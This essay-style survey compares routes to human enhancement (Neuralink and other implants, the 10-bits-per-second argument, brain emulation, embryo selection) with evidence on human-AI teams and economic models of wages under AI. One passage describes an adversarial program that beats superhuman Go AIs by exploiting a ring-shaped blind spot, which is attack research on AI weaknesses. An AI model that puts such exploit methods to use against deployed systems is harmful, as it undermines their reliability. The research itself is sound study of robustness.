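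Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, makes the N1 implant, which has 1,024 electrodes, according to the review *Advances in Neuromodulation and Digital Brain–Spinal Cord Interfaces for Spinal Cord Injury*. Vance, in *The Merge*, follows the company's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down and used to operate a screen with a stick in his mouth. In January 2024, a surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot sewed threads carrying the electrodes into his motor cortex. Arbaugh can now move a cursor by thinking about it. Some of the threads slipped out of his brain in the weeks after the surgery, and his control got worse until Neuralink rewrote the software.

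Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Neuralink reported a best speed of 8 bits per second for Arbaugh on a game of clicking squares in a grid, and about 10 for its engineers using a mouse. The man with ALS averaged 2.9 on a grid task. Devices outside the skull do much worse. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reported less than half a bit per second for a non-invasive interface, under a tenth of the mouse's rate in the same tests.

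More than 30 people now have a Neuralink implant. In late November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the company to start a pivotal trial, which a company needs before it can ask to sell a device. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, notes that Neuralink has not announced the trial's size or length. Myle, in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*, describes a separate speech trial in which the output imitates the patient's voice from before the illness. A competitor, Paradromics, announced in September that the first user of its fully implanted device had talked to her grandchildren on the phone in words she chose herself.

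Synchron avoids opening the skull. Its device, the Stentrode, is a mesh tube with 16 electrodes that doctors push through the jugular vein into a large vein beside the motor cortex, according to the clinical review *Brain-computer interface*. The operation is gentler, but the device has far fewer electrodes and must record through the wall of the vein. In June, Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026) reported that the company was preparing a pivotal trial for this year. On 12 November, Synchron stopped enrolling patients in its trial of the second-generation device because of a problem with the lead connecting the electrodes to the electronics. *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, adds that the company had found no safety hazard and that the FDA had not asked for the pause. Ten people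 had received the first-generation device, and one had used it for more than five years.

*Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces* (Hahn et al., 2026) reports that most of the arrays in 14 people kept picking up intended movements, for up to 7.3 years. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) reviews reports of neurological and wound complications around the time of surgery, side effects of stimulation, changes in the devices, and the loss of functions that users had come to depend on. The groups of patients are small and sometimes overlap, so nobody can calculate reliable complication rates, and Tu warns against treating any type of implant as generally safe. Someone who can't speak may reasonably accept that uncertainty, but it is much harder to justify for a healthy person who would gain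 nothing from the device.

More electrodes and better software will probably make these implants faster than a keyboard eventually. But they all read commands that the brain has already prepared for the muscles, so faster implants would help people express their thoughts without improving those thoughts.

### Writing to the brain

Kurzweil's merger also requires sending signals into the brain, since the results of computing in the cloud have to become part of the person's own thinking. Doctors have been sending simple signals into the nervous system for decades. Cochlear implants stimulate the hearing nerve and let many deaf people follow speech. Implants can also restore some sense of touch. Toohey (2026), in *Brain implant lets a paralyzed man feed himself and pet his dog*, describes Keith Thomas, who broke his neck in 2020. A set of brain implants now lets him drink from a cup and feel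 his dog's fur, and his arm strength rose by 86 per cent in 35 weeks. Some devices carry signals both ways. Alexander, in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, reports that one implant from the German company CorTec stimulated a stroke patient's brain to help him recover and also let him control a computer.

Implants for vision have been much less successful. Engineers tried for decades to restore sight by stimulating cells in the retina, but every patient remained legally blind, and the main companies went out of business and left their hardware in people's eyes.

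A 2018 experiment by Robert Hampson, Theodore Berger and colleagues is probably the closest anyone has come to writing something more like thought into the brain. Kurzweil had praised Berger's chips for imitating neurons in his 2001 essay. Hampson's team studied epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region that forms new memories. They recorded the activity that went with correct answers in a memory game, then stimulated the same region with a similar pattern. The patients' scores rose by about a third. The stimulation improved a mental ability, which deserves more attention than another implant that moves a cursor faster. But epilepsy often damages memory, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would raise a healthy person's memory above normal. It also strengthened memories the patients were forming themselves rather than inserting new ones.

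In the same essay, Kurzweil noted that a person who has learned French can't download it to anyone else, and he expected artificial neurons to have "quick downloading ports". Jiang (2026) argues in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that physical skills, at least, will never transfer this way. A pianist's skill depends on the size of her hands, the strength of her fingers and years of correcting her mistakes by ear. Copying her brain activity into someone with different hands would therefore be of little use, though stimulation might still help that person learn faster.

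Jiang leaves open whether anyone could write purely factual knowledge into a brain. No obvious law of nature prevents it, but nobody knows how a brain stores a fact such as the date of a battle. Two people who know the date probably store it in different patterns of connections, so an engineer would have to decode each person's brain separately before adding anything.

### Merge Labs and Subsense

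OpenAI's Sam Altman has long wanted humans to merge with AI. The Debrief's *Altman’s Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race* quotes a 2017 blog post in which he called a merger "probably our best-case scenario". His definition included becoming very close friends with a chatbot. He is now a cofounder of Merge Labs, in a personal capacity, and OpenAI joined its first funding round in January 2026. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says the company is combining biology, devices and AI to develop interfaces with much higher bandwidth. Another cofounder, Mikhail Shapiro, is known for using ultrasound to observe and control cells deep in the body. The announcement gives no results, and its description of Merge Labs as a research lab with a long-term mission seems accurate.

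Subsense, the company that Kurzweil advises, also wants to avoid surgery. It plans to send nanoparticles through the nose into the brain, where they would read from neurons and stimulate them. This is the closest project to Kurzweil's nanobots that investors can fund, although the particles are much simpler than robots. When the company introduced itself in 2025, it had not yet tried the method in people.

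Both companies are betting on a new kind of hardware, as Kurzweil's theory predicts will happen when an old kind reaches its limits. If either succeeds, the record of electrodes will be a poor guide to future progress. For now, the companies mainly show that some wealthy people consider today's electrodes inadequate for merging humans with AI.

### Ten bits per second

A faster link between brain and computer is useful only if the brain can produce information faster than fingers can convey it. Musk has said that Neuralink exists to solve "a bandwidth problem", because fingers are too slow for communicating with AI. Zheng and Meister (2024) argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that fingers are not the problem. They estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits per second.

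Typing is the simplest example. A very good typist manages 120 words per minute, or two per second, and a word has about five letters. Choosing a letter at random from the alphabet would take nearly 5 bits, but English is so predictable that each letter adds only about 1 bit of new information. This gives

2 words/s × 5 letters/word × 1 bit/letter = 10 bits/s.

Typists do depend on this predictability, and slow down a great deal when they have to type random letters.

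Zheng and Meister then looked for tasks in which the muscles could not limit the rate. In blindfold speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and one champion needed 5.5 seconds to memorise his, so he took in 65/5.5 ≈ 12 bits per second. Memorising a shuffled pack of cards gives a similar rate. The table compares their figures with the rate of the speech and cursor implant, whose 56 words per minute come to about 4.7 bits per second by the same method.

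| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Moving a cursor with the implant | 2.9 |
| Speaking through the implant | 4.7 |
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Typing at 120 words per minute | 10 |
| Memorising a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to speech, counted by words | 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading | 28–45 |
| Speaking, counted by sounds | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

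The eye alone takes in more than a billion bits per second, so the brain discards nearly everything it receives. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second however many electrodes it used, and that he could use a telephone instead. They think people feel faster than this because people mistake being able to do any one of about a thousand things in the next second for being able to do them all at once.

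The figure of 10 bits per second is roughly the middle of a range from 5 to 50, as the table shows, and depends on what one counts. *What Needs to be Known* (2025), a comparison of human speech with animal communication, cites 39 bits per second for speech measured by its sounds and 13 measured by its words. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times that including the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk would give a vastly higher rate, though he found the argument for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Even if the true figure were 50, a perfect interface would be five times as fast as a good typist, far short of the millionfold increase some have imagined.

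Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics and so has an obvious interest, defends implants in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He accepts that behaviour is slow, but argues that a slow message can still need a detailed recording. A speed camera, for example, has to take a sharp photograph to read the few characters on a number plate. He also argues that people care about experience as well as decisions. Someone who throws a basketball into the left hoop for a cat and the right hoop for a dog makes a one-bit choice each time, but would not enjoy the game if a robot threw the ball. Both points are good reasons to give paralysed or blind patients better implants, but neither suggests that better implants would make anyone more intelligent.

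Jiang raises the more difficult possibility that people might have a faster stream of thought that these measurements miss, because they all come from people acting through ordinary bodies. The speedcubers are some evidence against this, because they took about as long to memorise the cube as to turn it, and memorising hardly involves the muscles. But nobody has measured the inner stream directly. Jiang also notes that software can save time by predicting what a user is about to say. The user still has to confirm the prediction, and the more the software guesses, the more of their time the user spends checking.

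Kurzweil could give a better reply than any of these. The limit of 10 bits per second applies to a person's actions, and he wants to add to the processing that comes before them. By Zheng and Meister's figures, a single neuron in the cortex carries about 10 bits per second, so a million nerve fibres connecting two regions of the brain might carry ten million bits per second. An artificial region connected in the same way could exchange information with the brain at that rate. The person would still act at 10 bits per second but might choose much better actions, just as a grandmaster chooses better chess moves than a beginner although the moves contain no more bits.

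This seems right to me as a matter of logic — the trouble is that it concerns a device that nobody has built.

No current implant comes close to stimulating a million separate fibres in a meaningful way. If the artificial region only supplied good decisions, an unenhanced person could get the same decisions from an AI on a phone, because a screen can convey 10 bits per second.

The limit also affects how much a person can learn. Someone who took in 10 bits a second for a hundred years without sleeping would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. Meta's Llama 3, an AI model from 2024, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. At four letters per token and one bit per letter, that is nearly two thousand times as much.

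### Copying a brain

Emulation would avoid the slow link by moving the whole mind to a computer. Engineers would scan a brain in enough detail to find every neuron and connection, reconstruct the wiring diagram (called a connectome), and simulate it. In 2001, Kurzweil described two ways of scanning. One was to freeze a brain and examine it in very thin slices. The other was to send billions of nanobots through the capillaries of a living brain. He preferred the second and called 2030 a conservative date for scanning this way. He also expected complete maps of the human brain's neurons and synapses by the third decade of the century, which ends in 2030.

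The method that has worked is to cut preserved tissue into thin sections, photograph them with an electron microscope, and use AI to trace each neuron from one section to the next. People then correct the AI's mistakes. In 1986, biologists published the wiring of a roundworm with 302 neurons. In 2024, the FlyWire consortium published the complete brain of an adult fruit fly, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A year later, the MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, about a five-hundredth of a mouse's brain, containing some 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

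The step from the worm map to the fly map took 38 years and about nine doublings in neuron count, or a little over four years per doubling. At that rate, the first complete human map would arrive shortly after 2100. Two data points are a very weak basis for a forecast, and AI is making the tracing much faster, so the map could arrive a lot earlier, though 2030 is very unlikely. No one has built anything like the nanobots either.

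Kurzweil also underestimated the amount of detail. In 2001, he thought a planned scan of a mouse at just under 200 nanometres was close to the resolution needed. Recent maps use points about 4 nanometres across in sections about 33 nanometres thick, which means roughly 15,000 times as much data for the same volume. He put the data from a whole human brain at thousands of trillions of bytes. When researchers at Harvard and Google mapped about a cubic millimetre of human cortex, the images alone took up 1.4 thousand trillion bytes, and a brain is more than a million times as large. (A finished wiring diagram would be much smaller than the images, so his figure may be less wrong than it looks.)

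The worm's wiring has been public for forty years, but researchers still struggle to reproduce its behaviour from the wiring alone, because a connectome doesn't show how strong each connection is or how chemicals in the brain alter it. There has been more progress with the fly. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron in the fly map the same simple electrical rules, switched on the neurons that taste sugar, and correctly predicted which other neurons would make the fly feed. In 2025, a team using the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku simulated a mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons, but built its wiring from general data about mice rather than copying a particular mouse's brain.

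Slicing also kills the brain, and philosophers disagree about whether the copy would be the same person. A perfect copy would be no more intelligent than the original, though engineers could run it faster, duplicate it or try to improve it. By then, it would be competing with AI developed without copying a brain.

### Choosing embryos

Genetic enhancement is the only one of the three methods that parents can already buy, though only in a weak form. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic takes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA. A computer adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to give each embryo a score, and the parents choose the embryo with the highest.

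The expected gain in IQ is roughly

gain = k × 15 × √(R²/2),

where 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, R² is the share of the differences in IQ that the score can predict, and k depends on the number of embryos. The division by 2 is there because siblings share parents, so only about half of the genetic variation appears within a family. With ten embryos, k is 1.54. A score that predicts 5 per cent of the differences gives 3.7 points, and one that predicts 10 per cent gives 5.2.

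These figures are optimistic, since many couples have fewer than ten usable embryos, and the chosen one may not lead to a birth. In 2019, Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 IQ points. Better genetic scores would increase the gain, but Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated in 2014 that choosing among ten embryos could add at most about 11.5 points, even if the score captured essentially all of the relevant genetic differences. Choosing among a hundred would add about 19. That would be a large gain for one child, and an enormous one if a whole society did it, but the child would still be within the normal human range.

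Selection also cannot enhance anyone already alive. A child conceived today would be about two years old in 2029 and about 18 in 2045. Repeating the selection with that child's own embryos would take another 20 or 30 years. Shulman and Bostrom discuss avoiding this wait by growing eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells, so that several generations of selection could take place in the laboratory. If this worked in humans, the gains could be much larger, but the resulting children would still have to grow up.

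### The pace of each route

The figures in the table measure different things, and none measures intelligence directly, so the table is useful only for comparing orders of magnitude. The AI figure is the time horizon from METR's tests.

| Route | Measure | Pace so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Length of tasks it can finish | Doubles about every four months |
| Implants | Electrodes in one device | From 96 in 2004 to 1,024 in 2024, doubling about every six years |
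| Emulation | Neurons in the largest complete brain map | From 302 in 1986 to 139,000 in 2024, doubling about every four years |
| Embryo selection | Expected IQ of a child | Perhaps 2 to 5 points per generation |

At the historical rate, an implant with a million electrodes is almost sixty years away. A new kind of hardware or AI that does the research could shorten that a great deal, and Kurzweil is counting on both. But AI that can redesign brain implants in a few years can presumably redesign itself in the meantime, so its help would not obviously close the gap between humans and AI.

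### Would enhancement become cheap?

Some people worry that only the rich would have one of these methods if it worked. Kurzweil answers that new technology is expensive while it works badly and cheap by the time it works well, as happened with phones.

Surgery has mostly not become cheaper the way electronics have, because each implant needs an operating theatre, trained staff and years of follow-up. The best precedent is the cochlear implant, a successful electronic device that surgeons have been fitting for more than forty years. Its electronics have improved enormously, yet in the United States the treatment still costs tens of thousands of dollars, and most adults who could benefit don't have one. Upgrading an old implant may also require another operation, and Tu notes that there is little data on taking implants out.

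Embryo selection shows the same split between cheap information and expensive medical care. Genome sequencing has become as cheap as Kurzweil would expect, but a single cycle of IVF in the United States still costs well over $10,000, nearly fifty years after the first IVF birth.

Kurzweil's argument would be much stronger for nanobots or for particles that enter through the nose, since a factory could make those and nobody would need a surgeon. Robots could also make surgery cheaper, and Neuralink already uses one to insert its threads. A robot that did the whole operation without expensive staff standing by would probably make implants affordable. By then, though, machines would have replaced some of the most highly trained workers, and many people hoping to buy an implant might already have lost their incomes.

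## Experiments on people working with stronger machines

People who cannot or will not enhance their brains can still use AI tools, which keep improving. A person with AI can do much better than the same person without it, yet still do worse than the AI alone. Researchers call the gain over the unaided person "augmentation" and reserve "synergy" for teams that beat both the person alone and the AI alone. Without synergy, an employer who cares only about results has no reason to keep the person involved. Games are a good place to look for synergy because machines surpassed people at them long ago.

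### Human-computer chess

After losing a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov introduced a form of chess in which players could consult a computer during the game. Eight "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008 let teams use any help they liked. With four teams left in the first one, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the strongest player on the planet was a grandmaster with a computer. Four days later, ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that two amateurs with three computers had won, beating teams of strong grandmasters. The amateurs were rated 1685 and 1398, ordinary club strength. Computers alone did no better than the grandmasters. Hydra, one of the most powerful chess machines of the time, failed to get through the opening stage,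 according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament*.

*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) describes the freestyle teams as better than the best humans and the best machines of their day. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan found more mixed results in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He used a later program, Stockfish 4, to grade 850 performances by freestyle teams and about as many by computers alone from the same years. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places for matching Stockfish's moves, but their errors were slightly larger on average than the computers' errors. Raw computing power was also catching up with good teamwork. Nickel's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* reports that an engine running on 32 processors outdid the experienced human players in the sixth event.

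Engines have since become far stronger. If people still add anything, it should show in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the best all use engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, the American player Jon Edwards recalls that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses. When Edwards won the 32nd, every player except the one who came last won at most two games and lost at most two, according to the forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champio*.

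Edwards argues in American Chess Magazine (2023) that the best players still don't let engines choose their moves. His example is a bishop move from his own play that engines missed because it seemed to lose a piece. So a world-class player with months to think may still add a win or two per tournament. This is hard to confirm, because if the engine is already good enough to draw, the results wouldn't show whether the person helped or hurt.

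In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) write that once the machine is far ahead, the person has few chances to improve its moves but many to spoil them. They also cite tournament evidence that as chess engines improved, ordinary chess skill mattered less and skill at choosing and tuning programs mattered more. That work gives people something to do, at least for a while, though programs can learn to do it too.

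### Go after AlphaGo

A machine's victory at Go made human players better. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best professionals, in 2016. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a superhuman program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had played between 1950 and 2021. The professionals made better decisions and tried more new ideas after AlphaGo. According to a Go forum's summary, *AI makes humans better*, 62 per cent of games contained novel strategies in 2016 and 88 per cent in 2018.

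Some of this improvement must be imitation, since a player who memorises a program's favourite openings will score better when a program rates the moves. But professionals also found strong moves that nobody had played before. They learned a great deal from the machines but did not catch up with them.

People later found a way to beat the strongest Go programs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained to find weaknesses in one of them, KataGo. The program won by exploiting KataGo's tendency to misjudge groups of stones that form a ring. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring around some of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo reacts too late to save it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method and used it without computer help. He beat KataGo and another top program, Leela Zero, and won 14 of 15 games against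 a third program.

KataGo's developer added examples of the attack to its training. The follow-up, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), found that a new version of the attack still won 65 per cent of games against the retrained program, although people find the positions easy to play correctly. A machine can therefore be far better than people on average and still have gaps that a person could fill. But another machine found this gap, after human professionals had played against such programs for years without noticing it.

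### Teams against the better of the two

Go and chess are unusual tasks, so broader evidence comes from experiments that test people and machines separately and together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in performance using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two groups in standard deviations. On average, teams scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the person or machine did better alone.

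The average combines gains and losses. The team beat both the person and the AI by 0.46 when the person was the better of the two, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. If AI permanently surpasses people, they will always be in the second situation, which is bad news for anyone who hopes to keep pace by using AI as a tool.

Most of the AI systems in those experiments are now obsolete. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies, and covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. The ranges of uncertainty overlap with those of 2024, so there is no clear sign that teamwork has got worse, but it hasn't got better. Only 171 of the results include the AI's score on its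 own, and the human checks on the agents' work were small. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although this is only a correlation.

### When a person should overrule the machine

One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss in the 2024 paper illustrates the split. People received advice from an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. When identifying birds, they scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI.

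A person can improve on a more accurate machine's answers only if they have useful knowledge that the machine lacks and recognise when it applies. The people judging hotel reviews had almost none, since they were right only 55 per cent of the time on a question with two possible answers. Random guessing would be right about half the time, even on the questions the machine got wrong, but nobody could tell which of those guesses were correct.

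Suppose a machine gets 10 per cent of yes-or-no questions wrong, a person gets 30 per cent wrong, and their errors are independent. In 100 questions, both are wrong on 3, only the machine is wrong on 7, and only the person is wrong on 27. If the person overrules the machine on a share h of those 7 and a share f of those 27, the team's error rate in per cent is

10 − 7h + 27f.

The person helps only if 7h is greater than 27f, where h is the share of the machine's wrong answers that the person overrules and f is the share of its right answers that the person overrules. This means h has to be almost four times f. In general, if the machine's error rate is m and the person's is q, h/f has to exceed q(1 − m)/[m(1 − q)].

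Someone who overrules the machine on half of the 7 and a tenth of the 27 passes this test. The table shows what happens if that person keeps the same habits but uses a machine that is wrong only 1 per cent of the time.

| | Machine wrong 10% of the time | Machine wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Only the machine is wrong | 7% | 0.7% |
| Only the person is wrong | 27% | 29.7% |
| Team's error rate with these habits | 9.2% | 3.6% |
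| Team's error rate with perfect overruling | 3% | 0.3% |
| h/f needed to help at all | 3.9 | 42 |

The person used to lower the machine's error rate slightly and now more than triples it, without having become any worse at the task. This calculation also favours the person by assuming that their errors and the machine's are independent. If people tend to get the same questions wrong as the machine, the person can catch even fewer of its mistakes. The ring in Go is the opposite case, because the machine fails on something that people easily recognise.

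### Learning and conversation

People might learn when to overrule a machine if they could see how often they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten had told participants the correct answers during the task. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 questions with no practice. When participants received both the correct answers and the AI's explanations, human–AI teams tended to outperform the better of the human or the AI working alone, with an effect size of about 0.3. With explanations alone, they fell short by about the same amount. No experiment had deliberately varied the feedback, and the positive result rests on only 24 measurements, but the paper's criticism that researchers have mostly tested beginners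 is fair.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for synergy. It analyses 667 people's answers to questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 55.5 per cent right, OpenAI's GPT-4o alone got 71 per cent, and people who could chat with GPT-4o did better than either. They improved even on questions that GPT-4o could not solve alone, so they were not simply copying its answers. In a second dataset, people who received the AI's advice but could not talk to it did worse than unaided people on every question the AI got wrong.

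A conversation can produce an answer that neither side started with, but my example excludes this. The gap in ability was also small. By the formula above, people using GPT-4o needed to overrule it only about twice as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the same people would improve much less on a model that got nearly all the questions right.

### Doctors and forecasters

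Medical trials show that results depend heavily on how people and AI work together. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74, while the model alone scored 16 points more than the unaided group. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a later trial with 70 clinicians, in which the clinician and the AI each gave an opinion and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 82 or 85 per cent, depending on who gave an opinion first, compared with 75 per cent using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90 per cent, but the difference from the teams was not statistically significant.

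Better teamwork made the clinicians more accurate, but they still added nothing measurable to the AI's performance. Written cases favour the AI because someone has already examined the patient and picked out the relevant facts. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested doctors in conditions closer to a real appointment, and AI raised their accuracy from 62.3 to 74.6 per cent. A doctor who notices that a patient is hiding something has information the AI lacks, at least until the AI can observe the patient too.

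AI systems have not yet overtaken professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professionals with the ten best AI systems on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Their lead was about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system.

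Forecasting also makes it easier to use a weaker partner, because one can average two probabilities without deciding whom to believe. As *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) explains, a weaker forecaster who makes different mistakes can add more than a stronger one who makes the same mistakes. Suppose neither forecaster is biased and the person's typical error is k times the machine's. The best weighted average gives the person a positive weight only if the correlation between their errors is below 1/k. If the errors are completely uncorrelated, the person's weight is

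1/(1 + k²),

and including the person reduces the mean squared error by the same fraction. That is half when the two are equally good, a fifth when the person's errors are twice as large, and about 1 per cent when they are ten times as large. A person whose mistakes are truly independent never becomes useless by this measure, but 1 per cent may not be worth a salary.

### Software developers

METR's trials of programmers measure only augmentation, since they don't include AI working alone. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* summarises the first trial, in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks in early 2025 on software they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use it. They knew the code extremely well, so a general-purpose assistant had less to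 contribute.

METR (2026) began a follow-up with newer tools in August 2025. Ten developers from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4 per cent less, but both uncertainty ranges included no effect. The trial probably understates the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged participation.

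Without a good experiment, researchers can ask people how much AI helps them. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent thought AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. People are not very good at judging this. In the first trial, the developers overestimated AI's time savings by about 40 percentage points. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, instead starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculates that coding agents must have more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the code is as good as before, though some of his colleagues disagree.

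Doubling developers' productivity would be a large gain for them, but they keep up with AI only as long as it can't do the job without them. The same tools also take over more of the job, and these trials can't show how much of the final result still depends on the person.

### What a closer link might change

All these people worked with AI through a screen or a keyboard. Ciancarini and Pareschi distinguish such cooperation between separate agents from a tighter integration in which human and machine decide as one system. Merger in Kurzweil's sense would be an extreme case of integration, and nobody has tested it.

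Participants in the hotel experiment lacked the knowledge to judge when to overrule the machine, so a faster connection would not by itself fix the problem. Communicating that decision takes a single bit, and they had plenty of time to send it. A brain implant could help if it let people sense how confident the machine was, or draw on what it knew while they were still thinking. Riedl and Weidmann's results give this some support, since people who had a conversation gained more than those who received fixed advice. Years of daily use might also teach people when to trust the machine, which a session of 30 questions cannot do.

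Shoresh has simulated a partnership in which no person has to make that choice. The simulation combined Maia, a chess program that imitates human players, with the much stronger program Leela, and found that the team could in principle do better than either program alone. A merged mind might work similarly, with an artificial part deciding when to use the biological one. But the arithmetic of combining forecasts would still apply, so as the artificial part improved, the biological part's judgment should count for less on questions of fact or calculation, however fast the link between them.

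People can learn some concepts from stronger machines without being linked to them. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe a 2025 experiment in which researchers extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a superhuman program. The concepts were missing from human games, and the researchers taught them to four elite grandmasters using example positions. The grandmasters improved and could then use the concepts without a computer.

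## Economic models and labour data on people outcompeted by AI

Someone who can no longer improve on a machine's work at one task may still earn a living at another. The economic theory of comparative advantage explains why people can find paid work even when their competitors are better at everything. But it doesn't guarantee good pay, and in several economists' models wages collapse once AI can do nearly all work. People could still live well after such a collapse if they owned some of the machines or could vote themselves a share of the proceeds, so the worry is about politics as well as pay. The labour data of 2026 show a much smaller problem, mostly among people in their early twenties looking for office jobs, and economists disagree about whether AI caused it.

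### Comparative advantage

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith imagines an AI that is better than people at every job. With one unit of computing time, it can do $1,000 worth of medicine or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. A human doctor does $200 worth of medicine in an hour. Suppose she could also do $50 worth of engineering. Together they produce $2,200 if the AI does the engineering and she sees the patients, but only $1,050 if they swap. So she keeps her job, even though the AI is five times as good at it.

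The doctor has a comparative advantage in medicine because she gives up only 25 cents' worth of engineering for each dollar's worth of medicine she provides, while the AI gives up $2 worth. Everyone has a comparative advantage in something, even if they are bad at it.

The doctor's pay depends on a shortage of computing time. If companies build so many computers that the best remaining use for another unit of computing time is worth only $100, the AI will see patients too. If five of the doctor's hours do as much good as one unit of the AI's time, nobody will pay her more than $20 an hour. At $1 a unit, the most she can earn is 20 cents an hour. She still has a comparative advantage and can still find work, but it doesn't pay enough to live on.

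Smith expects computing time to stay valuable however plentiful it becomes, because a richer society keeps finding better uses for it. He is probably right that its value would never fall to zero, but the doctor's job depends on that value staying high. In a preface to the essay, which he first published in 2024, he stresses that he thinks good jobs for everyone are possible, not certain.

### When AI competes for land and energy

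Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, explains how wages could fall below the cost of staying alive. He starts from a standard model of the economy,

Y = A·L^a·K^b·W^c,

where Y is output, A is technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and railways, and W is land. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling labour, capital and land together doubles output. In a competitive market, a worker earns the output that one more worker would add, which is a·Y/L. If AI can do every job, each copy of it adds to L. Companies can copy software quickly, but they need years to build railways, and they can't make more land.

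The table uses illustrative exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land.

| What grows | Wage in goods, compared with before | Land a day's wage can rent, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Labour 100-fold | 16% | 1% |
| Labour and capital 100-fold | 63% | 1% |
| Labour and capital 100-fold, technology fourfold | 252% | 1% |

Faster building and better technology can more than make up for the fall in wages. They don't change the last column, because land rent is c·Y/W and rises with output. The wage divided by the rent is (a/c)·(W/L), which contains neither technology nor capital. A worker in the bottom row could buy two and a half times as many manufactured goods but rent only a hundredth as much land. Because growing food takes land, farms would have to become far more productive to keep food affordable. The same arithmetic applies to energy if its supply is fixed.

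Before the Industrial Revolution, when wages fell too low to live on, people starved, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. AI removes this lower limit on wages, since they can settle at whatever it costs to run a machine.

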